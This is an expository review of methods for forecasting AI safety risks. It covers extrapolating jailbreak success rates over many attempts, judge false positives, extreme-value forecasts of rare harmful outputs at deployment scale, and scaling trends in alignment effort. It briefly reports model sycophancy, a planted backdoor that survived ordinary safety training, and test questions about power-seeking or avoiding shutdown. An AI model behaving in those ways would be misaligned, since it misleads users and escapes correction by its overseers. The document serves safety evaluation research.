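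Feng and colleagues tested three attack methods on two models with two judges, making 10,000 attempts on each of 159 harmful requests for each of the 12 combinations. They forecast ASR@1000 from 100 attempts per request. The 12 errors in their results table average 1.66 percentage points, which matches the abstract, though the introduction gives 1.25. The plug-in forecast's errors average 12.04 points. In another comparison with the same budgets, the average errors were 1.8 points for their method and 9.4 for the plug-in forecast, so their method reduced the error by a factor of about five to seven.

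The plug-in forecast is a very weak baseline here. For 1,000 attempts, it predicts a success probability of at least 99.99% for any prompt with even one success in 100 attempts, and zero for the rest. The plug-in ASR@1000 is therefore nearly equal to the measured ASR@100, and beating it by a wide margin mainly shows that attacks continue to succeed after the hundredth attempt.

The table gives five of the 12 combinations, with the attacks labelled by letter. One judge is a classifier published with the HarmBench benchmark, and the other is GPT-4.1 mini.

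| Attack, model, judge | Plug-in forecast | Anchored forecast | Measured ASR@1000 | Forecast failure ÷ measured failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, GPT-4.1 mini, HarmBench | 63.4% | 74.3% | 75.2% | 1.04 |
| B, GPT-4.1 mini, GPT | 67.0% | 82.5% | 88.6% | 1.5 |
| B, Llama 3.1 8B, GPT | 65.4% | 88.9% | 88.0% | 0.93 |
| C, Llama 3.1 8B, HarmBench | 86.5% | 96.4% | 98.7% | 2.7 |
| C, GPT-4.1 mini, HarmBench | 97.5% | 99.7% | 99.97% | about 10 |

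Errors in percentage points shrink as the attack success rate approaches 100%, whether or not the forecasting model is good. In the last row the error is 0.26 points, but the forecast share of requests that withstand every attempt is about ten times the true share. Nine of the 12 forecasts were too low and two were too high, so the method tends to make AI models look slightly safer than they are.

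Feng and colleagues tested whether the success rates followed a beta distribution. Nine combinations passed at the 5% level, but the one in the fourth row of the table was among those that failed. Passing is weak evidence for the beta distribution, though, because a test on only 159 requests can miss a poor fit, just as tests on small samples rarely reject a power law.

The anchored formula can also be inverted to estimate how many attempts an attacker needs to reach a target success rate, such as 95%. The three published estimates, based on 200 attempts per request, were 466, 382 and 197, and the true numbers were 484, 320 and 223. The first two are short extrapolations, and the third isn't an extrapolation because 197 is within the 200 attempts already sampled. Longer extrapolations would be very sensitive to the exponent, as are estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss.

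Feng and colleagues also asked how to divide a fixed budget between prompts and attempts. In a simulation with a total of 10,000 attempts, their estimate of b was most precise with about 10 attempts on each of 1,000 prompts. This result assumes that the beta distribution is correct. Singh and Singh's ranges suggest that an evaluator who doubts this assumption should use fewer prompts and more attempts on each. Additional prompts make the fitted parameters more precise, but checking whether the distribution has the right shape near zero requires more attempts per prompt.

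### Prompts that never succeed

A beta distribution gives no prompt a success rate of exactly zero, so the forecast ASR@k always approaches 100%, even if a share π of prompts can never succeed and the true curve levels off at 1 − π.

Suppose that 36.6% of prompts remain unbroken after 100 attempts. If all of them are impossible to break, the failure rate stays at 36.6% at any larger number of attempts. If instead every prompt in the set has the same success rate of about 0.01 per attempt, the failure rate at 1,000 attempts is 0.366^10, or 0.004%. Singh and Singh prove that the failure rate at 1,000 attempts lies between these two values for any distribution of success rates. The beta assumption determines where in this range the anchored forecast of 25% falls.

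Feng and colleagues describe an extended model with π as a third parameter, and Kazdan and colleagues fitted a similar one. The data may contain little information about π. An attack on a prompt with a success rate of 1/k has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in k attempts, so ASR@k depends on whether the rate is 1/k or zero. But ruling out a rate of 1/k for a single prompt with 95% confidence takes about 3k failed attempts, more than measuring ASR@k directly. Pooling many prompts helps only if their rates follow the assumed distribution.

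The hardest-first rule is useful here because it concentrates attempts on those prompts. Kazdan and colleagues simulated 100 problems, half with a success rate of 0.3 and half impossible. When every problem got the same number of attempts, the forecast of pass@1000 was too high and improved slowly as the budget grew. With the hardest-first rule, the forecast quickly approached the true value of 50%. The gap between 0.3 and zero is much wider than evaluators could expect with real prompts.

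### Attempts that learn from earlier ones

Every formula in this section assumes that the attempts on a prompt are independent and have the same chance of success, which isn't true of many attacks. In one of the methods tested in *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026), each new attempt depends on the model's last reply and the judge's verdict on it. Kazdan and colleagues explicitly exclude such methods from their forecasts.

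If attempt j succeeds with probability p_j after j − 1 failures, the chance that all k attempts fail is (1 − p_1)·(1 − p_2)·…·(1 − p_k). Suppose the probability starts at 0.1% and rises by 0.1 percentage points with each attempt. The chance of a success within 50 attempts is then 73%, compared with 5% if the probability had stayed at 0.1%. A forecast that assumes a constant probability would be too low here. It can also be too high, because a series of attempts may get stuck on variations of an approach that doesn't work, so that later attempts add little.

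The order of such attempts matters, so an evaluator can't treat a random selection of k of them as a typical run of k attempts. Even the direct estimate for k below n fails for this reason. The formulas can still forecast success against the number of runs of the whole procedure, if each run starts afresh and counts as one attempt.

### Judge errors that grow with the number of attempts

ASR@k counts a prompt as broken if the judge accepts even one of k answers, so a judge's rare mistakes accumulate. If the judge wrongly accepts a share f of failed answers, and its mistakes are independent, the probability of at least one false success in k failed attempts is

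1 − (1 − f)^k.

| False-positive rate f | k = 50 | k = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.5% | 9.5% |
| 0.1% | 4.9% | 63% |
| 1% | 39.5% | more than 99.9% |

A judge that is right about 99.9% of failed answers would therefore produce an ASR@1000 of 63% for a model that never gave a harmful answer. To keep this figure below 5%, f must be below about 1 in 20,000. Confirming such a low rate with 95% confidence would require the judge to label nearly 60,000 failed answers without a false alarm.

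Measured false-positive rates are often much higher. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of automatic judges for mathematical answers, cites rates of 33.6% for one judge and 2.0% for another. Judging harmful answers is a different task, but the choice of judge can greatly change the result there too. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), Nguyen, Menon and colleagues sent each of 50 harmful requests to an older Llama model 100 times without any attack. A check for refusal phrases gave an ASR@100 of 100%, a trained classifier gave 80%, and a language model with detailed scoring instructions gave 50%. An informal manual reading gave about 42%. Some answers the automatic methods accepted were incoherent.

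The independence assumption exaggerates the problem if a judge's mistakes cluster on certain prompts. Suppose f is 1% on a tenth of the prompts and zero on the rest, so the average is still 0.1%. Then only about 10% of prompts get a false success within 1,000 attempts, instead of 63%. But clustered mistakes are also harder to remove by asking for a second opinion. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) notes that a judge's repeated verdicts on the same answer are not independent, and *Checking the Checkers* cites a finding that nine leading judges provide only about two independent votes.

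False successes matter most on the hardest prompts, which also determine the forecast. With f = 0.1%, about 9% of accepted answers are false on a prompt with a true success rate of 1%, but 91% are false on a prompt with a rate of 0.01%. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) had human experts check accepted answers to mathematical problems and found this pattern. The more attempts a model had needed to pass the automatic check, the more often its accepted answer was wrong.

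Two studies of attacks disagree about how much this changes reported results. In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), a method based on repeated sampling had the highest ASR in one comparison and the lowest after a correction for false positives. *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) reports that repeated sampling remained highly effective after a correction, although success rates fell considerably in some settings. The first study's correction multiplies the ASR by the share of accepted answers that are truly harmful, which treats each broken prompt as having only one accepted answer. The second study's correction estimates the chance that at least one accepted answer is truly harmful, and most prompts in that study had several. An evaluator can reduce the uncertainty by continuing the attack after the first accepted answer until there are several to check,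 as *A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends.

Backtests do not reveal judge errors, because the same judge scores both the attempts used for the forecast and those used to check it. For attack B on the Llama model, Feng and colleagues measured an ASR@1000 of 97.6% with the HarmBench judge and 88.0% with the GPT judge. Their forecast for each judge came within 1.2 points of the value measured with that judge.

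## Forecasting rare failures at deployment scale

The forecasts of attack success concerned repeated attempts on a fixed set of prompts, but a deployed model mostly receives queries that nobody has tested, possibly billions a day. Suppose one query in 100 million would lead a model to comply with a request it should refuse. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) point out in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* that a test on a million queries would probably include no such query, but a deployment of ten billion would include about a hundred. Even if 3,000 random queries produce no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as 0.1% (the 95% upper confidence limit), which would mean a million failures in a billion queries.

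Jones and colleagues try to forecast rare failures from a small test by measuring each query's elicitation probability and extrapolating from the few riskiest queries. They base the extrapolation on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample.

### Three kinds of tail

The central result of extreme value theory, the Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem, concerns the maximum of n independent values from the same distribution. If this maximum, suitably shifted and rescaled, settles into a fixed distribution as n grows, that distribution must belong to one of three families. The family depends only on the upper tail of the original distribution:

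- Gumbel: the tail falls faster than any power law, usually without an upper limit.
- Fréchet: the tail follows a power law.
- Reverse Weibull: the values have a finite upper limit.

The table shows the value that one draw in n exceeds, for an example or two from each family.

| Distribution | Family | n = 100 | n = 10,000 | n = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | Gumbel | 4.6 | 9.2 | 13.8 |
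| Normal | Gumbel | 2.3 | 3.7 | 4.8 |
| Power law (a share x^(−3) of values exceeds x) | Fréchet | 4.6 | 21.5 | 100 |
| Uniform between 0 and 1 | Reverse Weibull | 0.99 | 0.9999 | 0.999999 |

Every tenfold increase in n adds 2.3 to the exponential value and multiplies the power-law value by 2.15. The uniform values barely change because they are already close to their limit. The exponential and power-law values are the same at n = 100 but differ by a factor of seven at n = 1,000,000, so an analyst who picks the wrong family can make large errors when n is large.

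An extrapolation can be poor even when it assumes the right family. The normal distribution belongs to the Gumbel family, but its extremes grow more and more slowly as log n increases. A straight line in log n through the extremes at n = 10 and n = 100 gives 4.4 at n = 10,000, but the true value is 3.7.

### The Gumbel-tail method

Jones and colleagues assume a Gumbel tail for a transformed elicitation probability, which they call the elicitation score:

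ψ = −log(−log p).

With natural logarithms, p = 0.000001 gives a score of −2.6, p = 0.001 gives −1.9, and p = 0.9 gives 2.3. A score can be any number, positive or negative, so a line extended through the scores always converts back to a probability between 0 and 1. The method works as follows:

1. Estimate the elicitation probability of each of m evaluation queries, and convert it to a score.
2. Take the ten highest scores. For the i-th highest, estimate the share S of all queries that score at least as high, which is about i/m.
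3. Fit the line log S = aψ + b by ordinary least squares. The slope a is negative.
4. To forecast for n queries, set S = 1/n and solve for the score, which gives ψ = −(log n + b)/a. (The published formula has the opposite sign for b, apparently a misprint.)
5. Convert this score back to a probability, Q(n) = exp(−e^(−ψ)).

Combining the last two steps gives

−log Q(n) = e^(b/a)·n^(−1/|a|).

The power law in −log Q(n) therefore has exponent 1/|a|, or equivalently, 1/(−log p) has a power-law distribution across the riskiest queries. The power law does not hold for the probability itself or for the number of failures.

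Suppose the line fitted to a test of 1,000 queries gives the one-in-100 query a probability of 10^−6 and the one-in-1,000 query a probability of 10^−4. The negative base-10 logarithm of the probability falls from 6 to 4, so each further tenfold increase in n multiplies it by 2/3.

| Queries n | −log₁₀ Q(n) | Forecast for the worst query |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | 4 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 2.67 | 0.2% |
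| 100,000 | 1.78 | 1.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 1.19 | 6.5% |
| 1,000,000,000 | 0.35 | 45% |

Every query in this test would have had at most a tiny chance of producing the unwanted behaviour, but the worst of a billion queries is forecast to produce it almost half the time.

The same line gives two other forecasts. The first is how often a query's failure probability exceeds some threshold, such as 0.5. The analyst finds the n at which Q(n) equals 0.5, and the frequency is 1/n. The second is the aggregate risk, which is the probability of at least one failure when the model answers every query once. It can be high even if no single query is dangerous. For example, a million queries that each have a one-in-a-million chance of failure have a 63% chance of producing at least one.

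The choice of the Gumbel family rests on an analogy with pretraining, where the logarithm of a model's loss falls roughly linearly with the logarithm of compute. Jones and colleagues suggest that drawing more queries and keeping the worst resembles applying more optimisation, so the worst query's −log p might fall in the same way. They offer this as intuition, and the theorem alone does not exclude the other two families.

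### Tests on models from 2024

Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models behind them. They had a language model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. For most tests, the unwanted behaviour was one fixed harmful sentence per topic, so they could calculate its probability from the model's token probabilities without sampling. They then split the queries into separate evaluation sets of 100 to 1,000 and deployment sets of 10,000 to 90,000, and compared the forecast for each deployment set with the actual probability for its worst query.

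The baseline fitted a normal distribution to all the evaluation scores, which is the same as assuming that −log p is log-normal. A second set of tests used 100,000 system prompts (the instructions a developer gives a model before users interact with it) and multiple-choice questions about actions such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown. The table gives the average absolute error in the base-10 logarithm of each forecast, with the equivalent factor in brackets.

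| Forecast | Gumbel-tail method | Log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Worst query, harmful sentence | 1.7 (50) | 2.4 (250) |
| Frequency of queries above a threshold, harmful keyword | 0.80 (6) | 3.66 (4,500) |
| Aggregate risk from 1,000 evaluation queries | 1.3 (20) | 2.5 (300) |
| Worst system prompt, misaligned choice | 0.06 (1.1) | 0.12 (1.3) |
| Frequency of system prompts causing a misaligned choice | 1.05 (11) | 4.10 (13,000) |

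For the worst query, 72% of these forecasts were within a factor of ten, but a few very large errors raised the average log error to 1.67, a factor of about 50. Even if every forecast in the 72% had been off by a full factor of ten, a log error of 1, the other 28% would need an average log error of at least (1.67 − 0.72)/0.28 = 3.4, a factor of about 2,500, to produce that average. The method was therefore usually fairly close but sometimes wrong by several orders of magnitude. Many of these errors concern tiny probabilities, since the average absolute errors were all below 0.02. Forecasting one in a trillion when the truth is one in a billion is a log error of 3, but the difference hardly matters for a single query.

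Forecasts were much more accurate with a larger evaluation. With 1,000 queries, the average log error in the worst-query test was between 1.2 and 1.5 at every deployment size. With 100 queries, it was about 2 for most deployment sizes. That was little better than the baseline's error, which hardly improved with more data.

The Gumbel-tail method underestimated the risk of the worst query in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the log-normal baseline. Underestimates are the more dangerous error because they make a model look safer than it is. But an unbiased method would underestimate about half the time, so the Gumbel-tail method tends to forecast too high.

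The fixed-sentence tests miss harmful answers that use different words. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues sampled 100 to 500 answers to each of 10,000 queries and counted those that contained a key term. Their forecasts for the worst query had an average log error of 0.17, a factor of 1.5, compared with 0.47 for assuming that the worst deployment query would be no worse than the worst evaluation query. When the worst query's probability exceeded 0.5 only at deployment, the method predicted this 75% of the time. The log error is low partly because the results span a narrow range, since two probabilities between 0.1 and 1 can't differ by more than a factor of ten.

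### Why the fitted line can mislead

The errors in the ten fitted points are correlated, so the points can lie close to a line with the wrong slope. Even with maximum likelihood, the relative standard error of a power-law tail exponent estimated from ten values can't be much below 1/√10, or 32%. The exponent in the worked example is 0.176, and one standard error either way gives a range of 0.12 to 0.23. If the line pivots around the one-in-100 query, the forecast for 100,000 queries ranges from 0.2% to 6% across those exponents.

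Ordinary least squares adds a bias, which Schwarzer and Niekum calculated exactly. The fit places the highest of m scores at a share of 1/(m + 1), the average share of the population above the top score. But the fit uses logarithms, and the logarithm of the true share is on average lower than log(1/(m + 1)). The top scores are therefore rarer than the fit implies, so the forecast score rises too fast as n grows. Regressing log S on the score, instead of the score on log S, increases the bias because the points never lie exactly on a line.

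When the tail is perfectly exponential and the deployment is 100 times as large as the evaluation, the average forecast would be correct for a deployment 460 times as large as the evaluation. If the deployment is a million times as large as the evaluation, Schwarzer and Niekum's formula implies that the average forecast would be correct for a deployment about 86 times larger than the real one. This bias probably contributes to the low share of underestimates in the original tests. It is also consistent with Jones and colleagues' remark that their overestimates grow with the length of the forecast. Schwarzer and Niekum derived two corrections that remove the bias for any evaluation and deployment size, but not the random error. With 44 evaluation queries and 891 deployment queries, the typical error for an exponential tail is equivalent to misjudging the deployment size by a factor of about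 25.

If the tail isn't exponential, the line gives a forecast that is too high when scores have a finite upper limit and too low when the tail is heavier. Schwarzer and Niekum measured the probability that a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, would begin its reply with an offensive word when given real user prompts marked as toxic. With the deployment always ten times as large as the evaluation, the average forecast was too low with 1,000 evaluation prompts, slightly too high with 5,000, and much too high with 25,000. So a larger evaluation doesn't necessarily make the forecast more accurate if the shape of the tail keeps changing.

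The forecast fails more seriously when the evaluation misses the riskiest kind of query. Suppose one query in 100,000 belongs to an unusual kind that the model handles very badly. An evaluation of 1,000 queries has a 1% chance of including one, while a billion-query deployment would include about 10,000. The line would fit only the ordinary queries, and the ten highest scores would show no sign of the problem. This can happen even when evaluation and deployment queries come from the same distribution.

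Forecasts have greatly underestimated risk on real prompts. Schwarzer and Niekum tested eleven open models with 270 million to 32 billion parameters on the toxic prompts, fitting the line to evaluations of just 44 prompts. Every model's worst deployment prompt was riskier than forecast at some deployment size. At the size where each model's forecast was least accurate, the median underestimate ranged from a factor of 5 to 246 across models, with no clear trend in model size. These errors are larger than a typical forecast's because they come from the worst size for each model, and 44 prompts is a very small evaluation.

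Jones and colleagues acknowledge that a forecast based on ten scores is sensitive to which queries happen to be in the evaluation, and that the evaluation may be too small to reach the extreme tail. They give no uncertainty ranges for their forecasts, and they suggest testing which family fits each data set. They also assume that evaluation and deployment queries have the same distribution, although attackers may adapt to the model and users may find new uses for it.

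In their tests of the worst query, the deployment was at most 900 times as large as the evaluation. They argue that billions of queries would need only slightly more extrapolation on a log-log plot. But going from 1,000 queries to a billion is a factor of a million, about twice as far on a log scale as their longest test, and nobody has checked a forecast over that range.

### Sampling rare outputs more efficiently

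Extrapolation needs accurate elicitation probabilities to start from, and ordinary sampling is a slow way to measure small ones. If a model gives a harmful answer to some query once in 10,000 attempts, 500 samples will contain no harmful answer 95% of the time. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, use importance sampling instead. They draw answers from an altered copy of the model that misbehaves more often, then correct for the alteration:

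estimate = (1/k)·Σ h(x_i)·p(x_i)/q(x_i).

Here k is the number of samples, h is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise, p is the probability of the answer under the original model, and q is its probability under the altered copy. Suppose the altered copy gives harmful answers 20% of the time, and the ratio p/q for these answers averages 1/2,000. Then 500 samples contain about 100 harmful answers, and the estimate is 100/(500 × 2,000), or one in 10,000.

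They tested this on 313 harmful requests and five open models. The estimates generally agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary samples per request but used 10 to 20 times fewer samples. About 500 samples were enough to estimate a probability around one in 10,000. The comparison can't verify estimates much lower than that, because 10,000 ordinary samples would usually contain no harmful answers. Importance sampling can also give wrong estimates if the altered copy rarely produces the kinds of harmful answers that the original model gives. The method needs access to the model's weights and depends on an automatic judge.

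Small changes in a query can also greatly change the estimated risk. Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 harmless-looking rewordings of each request, without trying to get past the safeguards. For one request, they estimated the probability of a harmful answer from Microsoft's Phi-4 at about one in a million for the original wording and 19% for the riskiest rewording. A test that includes only one wording of each request could therefore miss most of the risk.

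They then used 30% of the 7,725 reworded queries to predict the worst case among the rest, and reported that their predictions reliably matched the actual worst case. This test is much easier than forecasting for deployment, because the remaining queries were only 2.3 times as numerous as those used for the prediction, and a random split puts rewordings of the same request in both groups.

In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) adapted rare-event methods from physics and engineering to study how often a small story-writing model produces text that is very hard to read. They repeatedly cut a story at some point, have the model rewrite the rest, and accept or reject the new version by a rule that favours unusual text. They then reweight the results to recover the original probabilities. They see these detailed estimates for a few prompts as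 a complement to extrapolation over many prompts.

A related approach divides a rare event into a series of more common ones. If a tenth of replies exceed some length, a tenth of those exceed a greater length, and a third of those reach the target, the overall probability is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.33, or 0.33%. The method estimates each share in turn, starting each stage from the most extreme replies so far. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) uses it to estimate how often models produce extremely long or repetitive replies. The method needs only the replies, so it works on commercial models whose weights are secret.

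For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at its high reasoning setting, the estimated probability of a reply of at least 20,000 tokens was 0.03%, based on 3,700 queries. Ordinary sampling with the same number of queries would have found only about one such reply. For GPT-5.4 at its highest setting, the estimate was 1.3%. The average estimates agreed with ordinary sampling in four cases where a direct check was practical, but the rarest cases were not checked.

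These probabilities apply to artificial prompts that the researchers generated from random numbers and the vocabulary of a small model. Using a different small model changed some estimates by up to a factor of a hundred. Eshra and colleagues therefore warn against reading their figures as deployment failure rates. Better sampling reduces the error in measuring a given set of prompts, but it doesn't help determine whether those prompts resemble what users will send.

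The best estimator also depends on how serious underestimates are relative to overestimates. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) compared methods on very small models, for outputs with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. When both kinds of error were penalized about equally, their new method, which also works in stages, did better than the best existing one in two of three models and nearly tied in the third. When underestimates were penalized much more, an older method that tends to overestimate could do better. A safety team that worries mainly about missed failures might therefore prefer a forecast that is reliably biased upward. The Gumbel-tail method's upward bias is not reliable, because the effect of a missing kind of query can outweigh it.

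### Training models to have predictable tails

A better forecasting formula can't help if the common queries contain no information about the rare ones. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore train the model itself to make the Gumbel-tail forecast more accurate. At each step, they randomly split a large set of queries into a small evaluation set and a large deployment set, fit the line to the evaluation set, and measure how badly it predicts the highest scores in the deployment set. They then adjust the model to reduce this error. The model could become more predictable by becoming more dangerous, so their main method blocks any part of an adjustment that would raise a query's risk score.

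The paper's main language-model test was a game in which a model must never reveal a secret password. By design, the attacks included a few unusually effective ones, rare enough that most evaluation sets contained none. Training Qwen3-0.6B in this way reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 on passwords it had not seen in training. Ordinary safety training and a statistical correction of the forecast each reduced it by less than a factor of six. Forecasts were typically off by a factor of nearly 60 before training (about 1.8 in the base-10 logarithm) and by a factor of about two afterwards. The highest probability of revealing a password fell by about 40 orders of magnitude.

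In a second test, an agent had to cross a grid with rare traps. The new method reduced the forecast's squared error by a factor of 14, and training the agent only to perform better reduced it by a factor of 15. After a statistical correction to both forecasts, the factors were 52 for the new method and 26 for performance training.

Training can improve the forecast by making the tail straighter, but also by pushing the highest scores closer together, which makes any line more accurate. In a later version of the password game, Schwarzer and Niekum estimated how much of the gain remained after they removed this second effect. None remained for their main method, but most did for a version they developed that limits how far the scores can move. That version reduced the squared error by a factor of 4.4 in the password game and 3.2 on the toxic user prompts.

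The first attempts on the toxic prompts also showed that a forecast can be good even when the model is broken. The forecasts improved greatly, but most of the trained models' replies consisted of asterisks. A safeguard meant to preserve normal behaviour had checked the wrong token. Schwarzer and Niekum do not count these runs as evidence for the method. Once the safeguard checked the right token, the gentler version answered 79 of 80 ordinary prompts normally.

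A model could likewise lower its risk score without becoming safer, for example by revealing the password later in its reply, since the score covers only the first token. Schwarzer and Niekum checked for this with 8,064 longer replies from a version with 4 billion parameters. The original model revealed the password in 388 of them, and the trained model in none. The models they trained had at most 8 billion parameters, and their new test sets contained only the kinds of queries used in training. If deployment includes a kind of query that training did not, the forecast could still be far too low.

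## Trends across model size and over time

In forecasts of attack success and rare failures, the model stays the same while the number of attempts or queries grows. Other forecasts compare models, for example to test whether larger ones take more effort to make safe, or to predict the length of the tasks next year's best model will complete. Each data point is then a whole trained model, so data points are scarce and expensive. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) reviewed published trends in safety properties across model size and found that most comparisons involve two to five sizes.

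### When each data point is a model

Models of different sizes in one family usually share their training data and methods. Fitting a trend within one family therefore avoids some confounding, but the trend may not apply to models trained differently. When several families are pooled, the larger models also tend to be newer, with better data and training, so a fit against size alone attributes the effects of all these differences to size.

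Different measurements can also trend in opposite directions as models in the same family get larger. Canale cites a comparison of the 7-billion-parameter and 72-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-VL, a model for images and text. The larger version relied much less on shortcuts in the wording of questions (4.7% versus 27.5%), but it was more sycophantic, more often going along with a user's mistaken claims about images (95.3% versus 72.4%).

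Plots of progress over time usually include only models that were among the best at release. When METR revised its time horizons in January 2026, it re-estimated 14 of 33 models, and one reason for leaving others out was that they had been far from the frontier at release. This selection suits the question of what the best available model can do, but it also favours models whose measurements happen to be too high. If developers release ten equally capable models, and each measurement is typically off by a factor of 1.5, independently of the others, the highest-scoring model will on average seem 1.9 times as capable as it is. With two models, the factor is 1.26. If the number of competitors grew from two to ten over several years, selection alone would add a factor of about 1.5 to the trend. That matters when comparing two recent models, but it is small compared with a trend that spans a factor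 of several hundred.

Most benchmark scores also have limits at 0% and 100%, or at 25% and 100% for a test with four options per question. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the score of model m on benchmark b with a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that levels off at both ends:

score = σ(α_b·(C_m − D_b)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, and α_b controls how steep the curve is. With α_b = 1, a one-unit gain in capability raises a score of 50% to 73%, but raises a score of 95% only to 98%. An analyst who extends a line from the steep middle will eventually forecast scores above 100%, and one who sees only the flat bottom can't tell how far away the steep part is. Ho and colleagues suspect their difficulty estimates for the newest benchmarks are too high for this reason.

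Fitting the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks puts all the models on one scale, even though few of them were tested on the same benchmarks. On that scale, the capability of the best models rose roughly linearly, by about 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67), although the fit used no dates.

### From compute to loss to accuracy

The relation between compute and accuracy on a particular task is often noisy, so many researchers forecast accuracy in two steps:

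1. Fit a loss curve to small training runs and extrapolate it to the compute of the large model.
2. Fit a second curve to the same small models, relating accuracy to loss, and read off the accuracy at the forecast loss.

The second step works because two models with the same pretraining loss tend to do about equally well on a task, even if one is larger and the other saw more data. A common formula, from a 2024 study by Gadre and colleagues, is

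accuracy = a·e^(cL) + b,

where L is the loss on a validation set (text held back from training) and c is negative. The formula gives a straight line when the analyst plots accuracy against e^(cL).

Any error in the forecast loss carries over to the forecast accuracy. With the made-up values a = 22.3, b = 0.25 and c = −2, accuracy is 40% at a loss of 2.5, 66% at 2.0 and 75% at 1.9. If the forecast loss is 2.0 but the true loss is 1.9, the forecast accuracy is nine points too low. The formula also isn't capped at 100%, and gives 116% at a loss of 1.6.

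The larger problem is that many tasks do not follow such a curve at all. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined the 46 tasks in the study by Gadre and colleagues and sorted them by how accuracy changed as loss fell. They called a task predictable if accuracy improved smoothly and lay close to a straight line after a transformation like the one above. Only 18 tasks, or 39%, met this description. They put the other 28 into five groups:

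- Inverse: accuracy gets worse as loss falls.
- Nonmonotonic: accuracy changes direction.
- Noisy: accuracy improves, but with a lot of scatter.
- Trendless: accuracy shows no clear relation to loss.
- Breakthrough: accuracy stays flat and then rises quickly, often along a sigmoid.

The main text gives no numerical threshold for a close fit, so another analyst might count somewhat more or fewer than 18.

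The choice of validation text can also change which models look better. Gadre and colleagues trained models on different collections of web text, including C4 and RedPajama. Lourie and colleagues compared these models' accuracy at a given loss on CoQA, a set of questions about short passages. The RedPajama models seemed better when they measured loss on C4, and the C4 models seemed better when they measured it on computer code. Each model's accuracy was the same in both comparisons, and only the loss on the horizontal axis changed.

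Lourie and colleagues then compared ten tasks that a second research group had also used, and showed three where the trends looked different. Accuracy on CommonsenseQA changed direction in one group's results and followed a clean curve in the other's. One possible cause is that the groups gave the models different numbers of answer choices. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, looked trendless in the second group's results, which Lourie and colleagues attribute to a narrow range of losses. A trend appeared in the first group's results, which covered a wider range.

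The BoolQ result suggests that the share of tasks that can be forecast is not fixed at 39%. Some tasks may look unpredictable because the models are too similar or too weak, and a wider range of models would help. Lourie and colleagues limit their conclusion to current practice and say that better methods may overcome these difficulties. Combining many benchmarks can also help. For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, Ho and colleagues' single capability number accounts for 81% of the variation in scores on average. But researchers can't use that number to forecast a particular dangerous ability that belongs to one of the irregular groups.

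### Alignment effort against model size

Canale applied the same kind of fit to safety work. For a given risk, he defines the alignment burden as the effort that a given training method needs to bring a model of size N to a fixed safety target. The effort can be an amount of compute or a number of training examples. He models it as

B(N) = a·N^α,

so a positive exponent here means that the burden grows with size.

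The decision rule compares α with 1. If the budget for safety work grows in proportion to N, the share of it that this risk uses up is proportional to N^(α−1). When α is below 1, the share shrinks, and Canale says that scaling helps. When α is near 1, safety work keeps pace. When α is above 1, the share grows without limit, which he calls alignment debt. If the budget instead grows as N^β, the threshold for α is β. For example, if training data grows in proportion to model size, training compute grows as N², so the threshold would be 2 for a budget that is a fixed share of training compute.

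Canale preregistered two studies, publishing the analysis plan beforehand so that he could not adjust it to suit the results. The first used public data on adversarial training, in which a model learns from attacks that have fooled it. It measured the compute needed to bring the attack success rate below 10% on Pythia models adapted to classify text. This compute grew as N^0.60, with a 95% interval for the exponent of 0.42 to 0.78. A model ten times as large therefore needs about 4 times as much defensive compute (95% interval 2.6 to 6). All the Pythia models trained on the same amount of text, so their pretraining compute grows in proportion to N, and 1 is the right threshold for the exponent. Defensive compute falls by about 60% relative to pretraining compute with each tenfold increase in model size.

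The second study was a pilot on Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. The exponent was −0.05 for correcting false answers and 0.48 for correcting risky dispositions that the models stated about themselves, so scaling helped with both. The exponent for sycophancy was 0.89, and Canale left the result undetermined. He also planted a backdoor, a hidden trigger that switches on bad behaviour. Training removed it within 256 examples when the trainer knew the trigger, but it survived ordinary safety training at four of the five sizes. Canale left that result undetermined too.

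So few sizes can't settle a case like sycophancy. Suppose a study has five sizes, evenly spaced on a log scale from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, and the measured burdens typically scatter around the line by a factor of 1.5. The standard error of the exponent is then 0.10. A fit to five points leaves only three degrees of freedom for estimating the scatter, so the 95% interval extends 3.2 standard errors either way instead of the usual two. An estimate of 0.89 would have an interval of 0.56 to 1.22, which covers all three of Canale's categories. Even with 20 sizes over the same range, the interval would run from 0.76 to 1.02. The estimate is also sensitive to individual points. When Canale added two more training runs at 72 billion parameters, the estimate for sycophancy fell from 0.89 to 0.83.

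Fits to small models can also be biased. If the total burden of safety work is a sum of power laws with different exponents, the terms with the largest exponents gradually dominate, so the local exponent rises with model size. Similarly, the slowest-falling term comes to dominate a falling sum of power laws. In a simulation by Canale, the fastest-growing of the risks that developers corrected had an exponent of 1.15, but a fit to the sizes an observer would see gave 0.91. The observer would expect the relative cost of safety work to fall, although in the long run the work becomes unaffordable.

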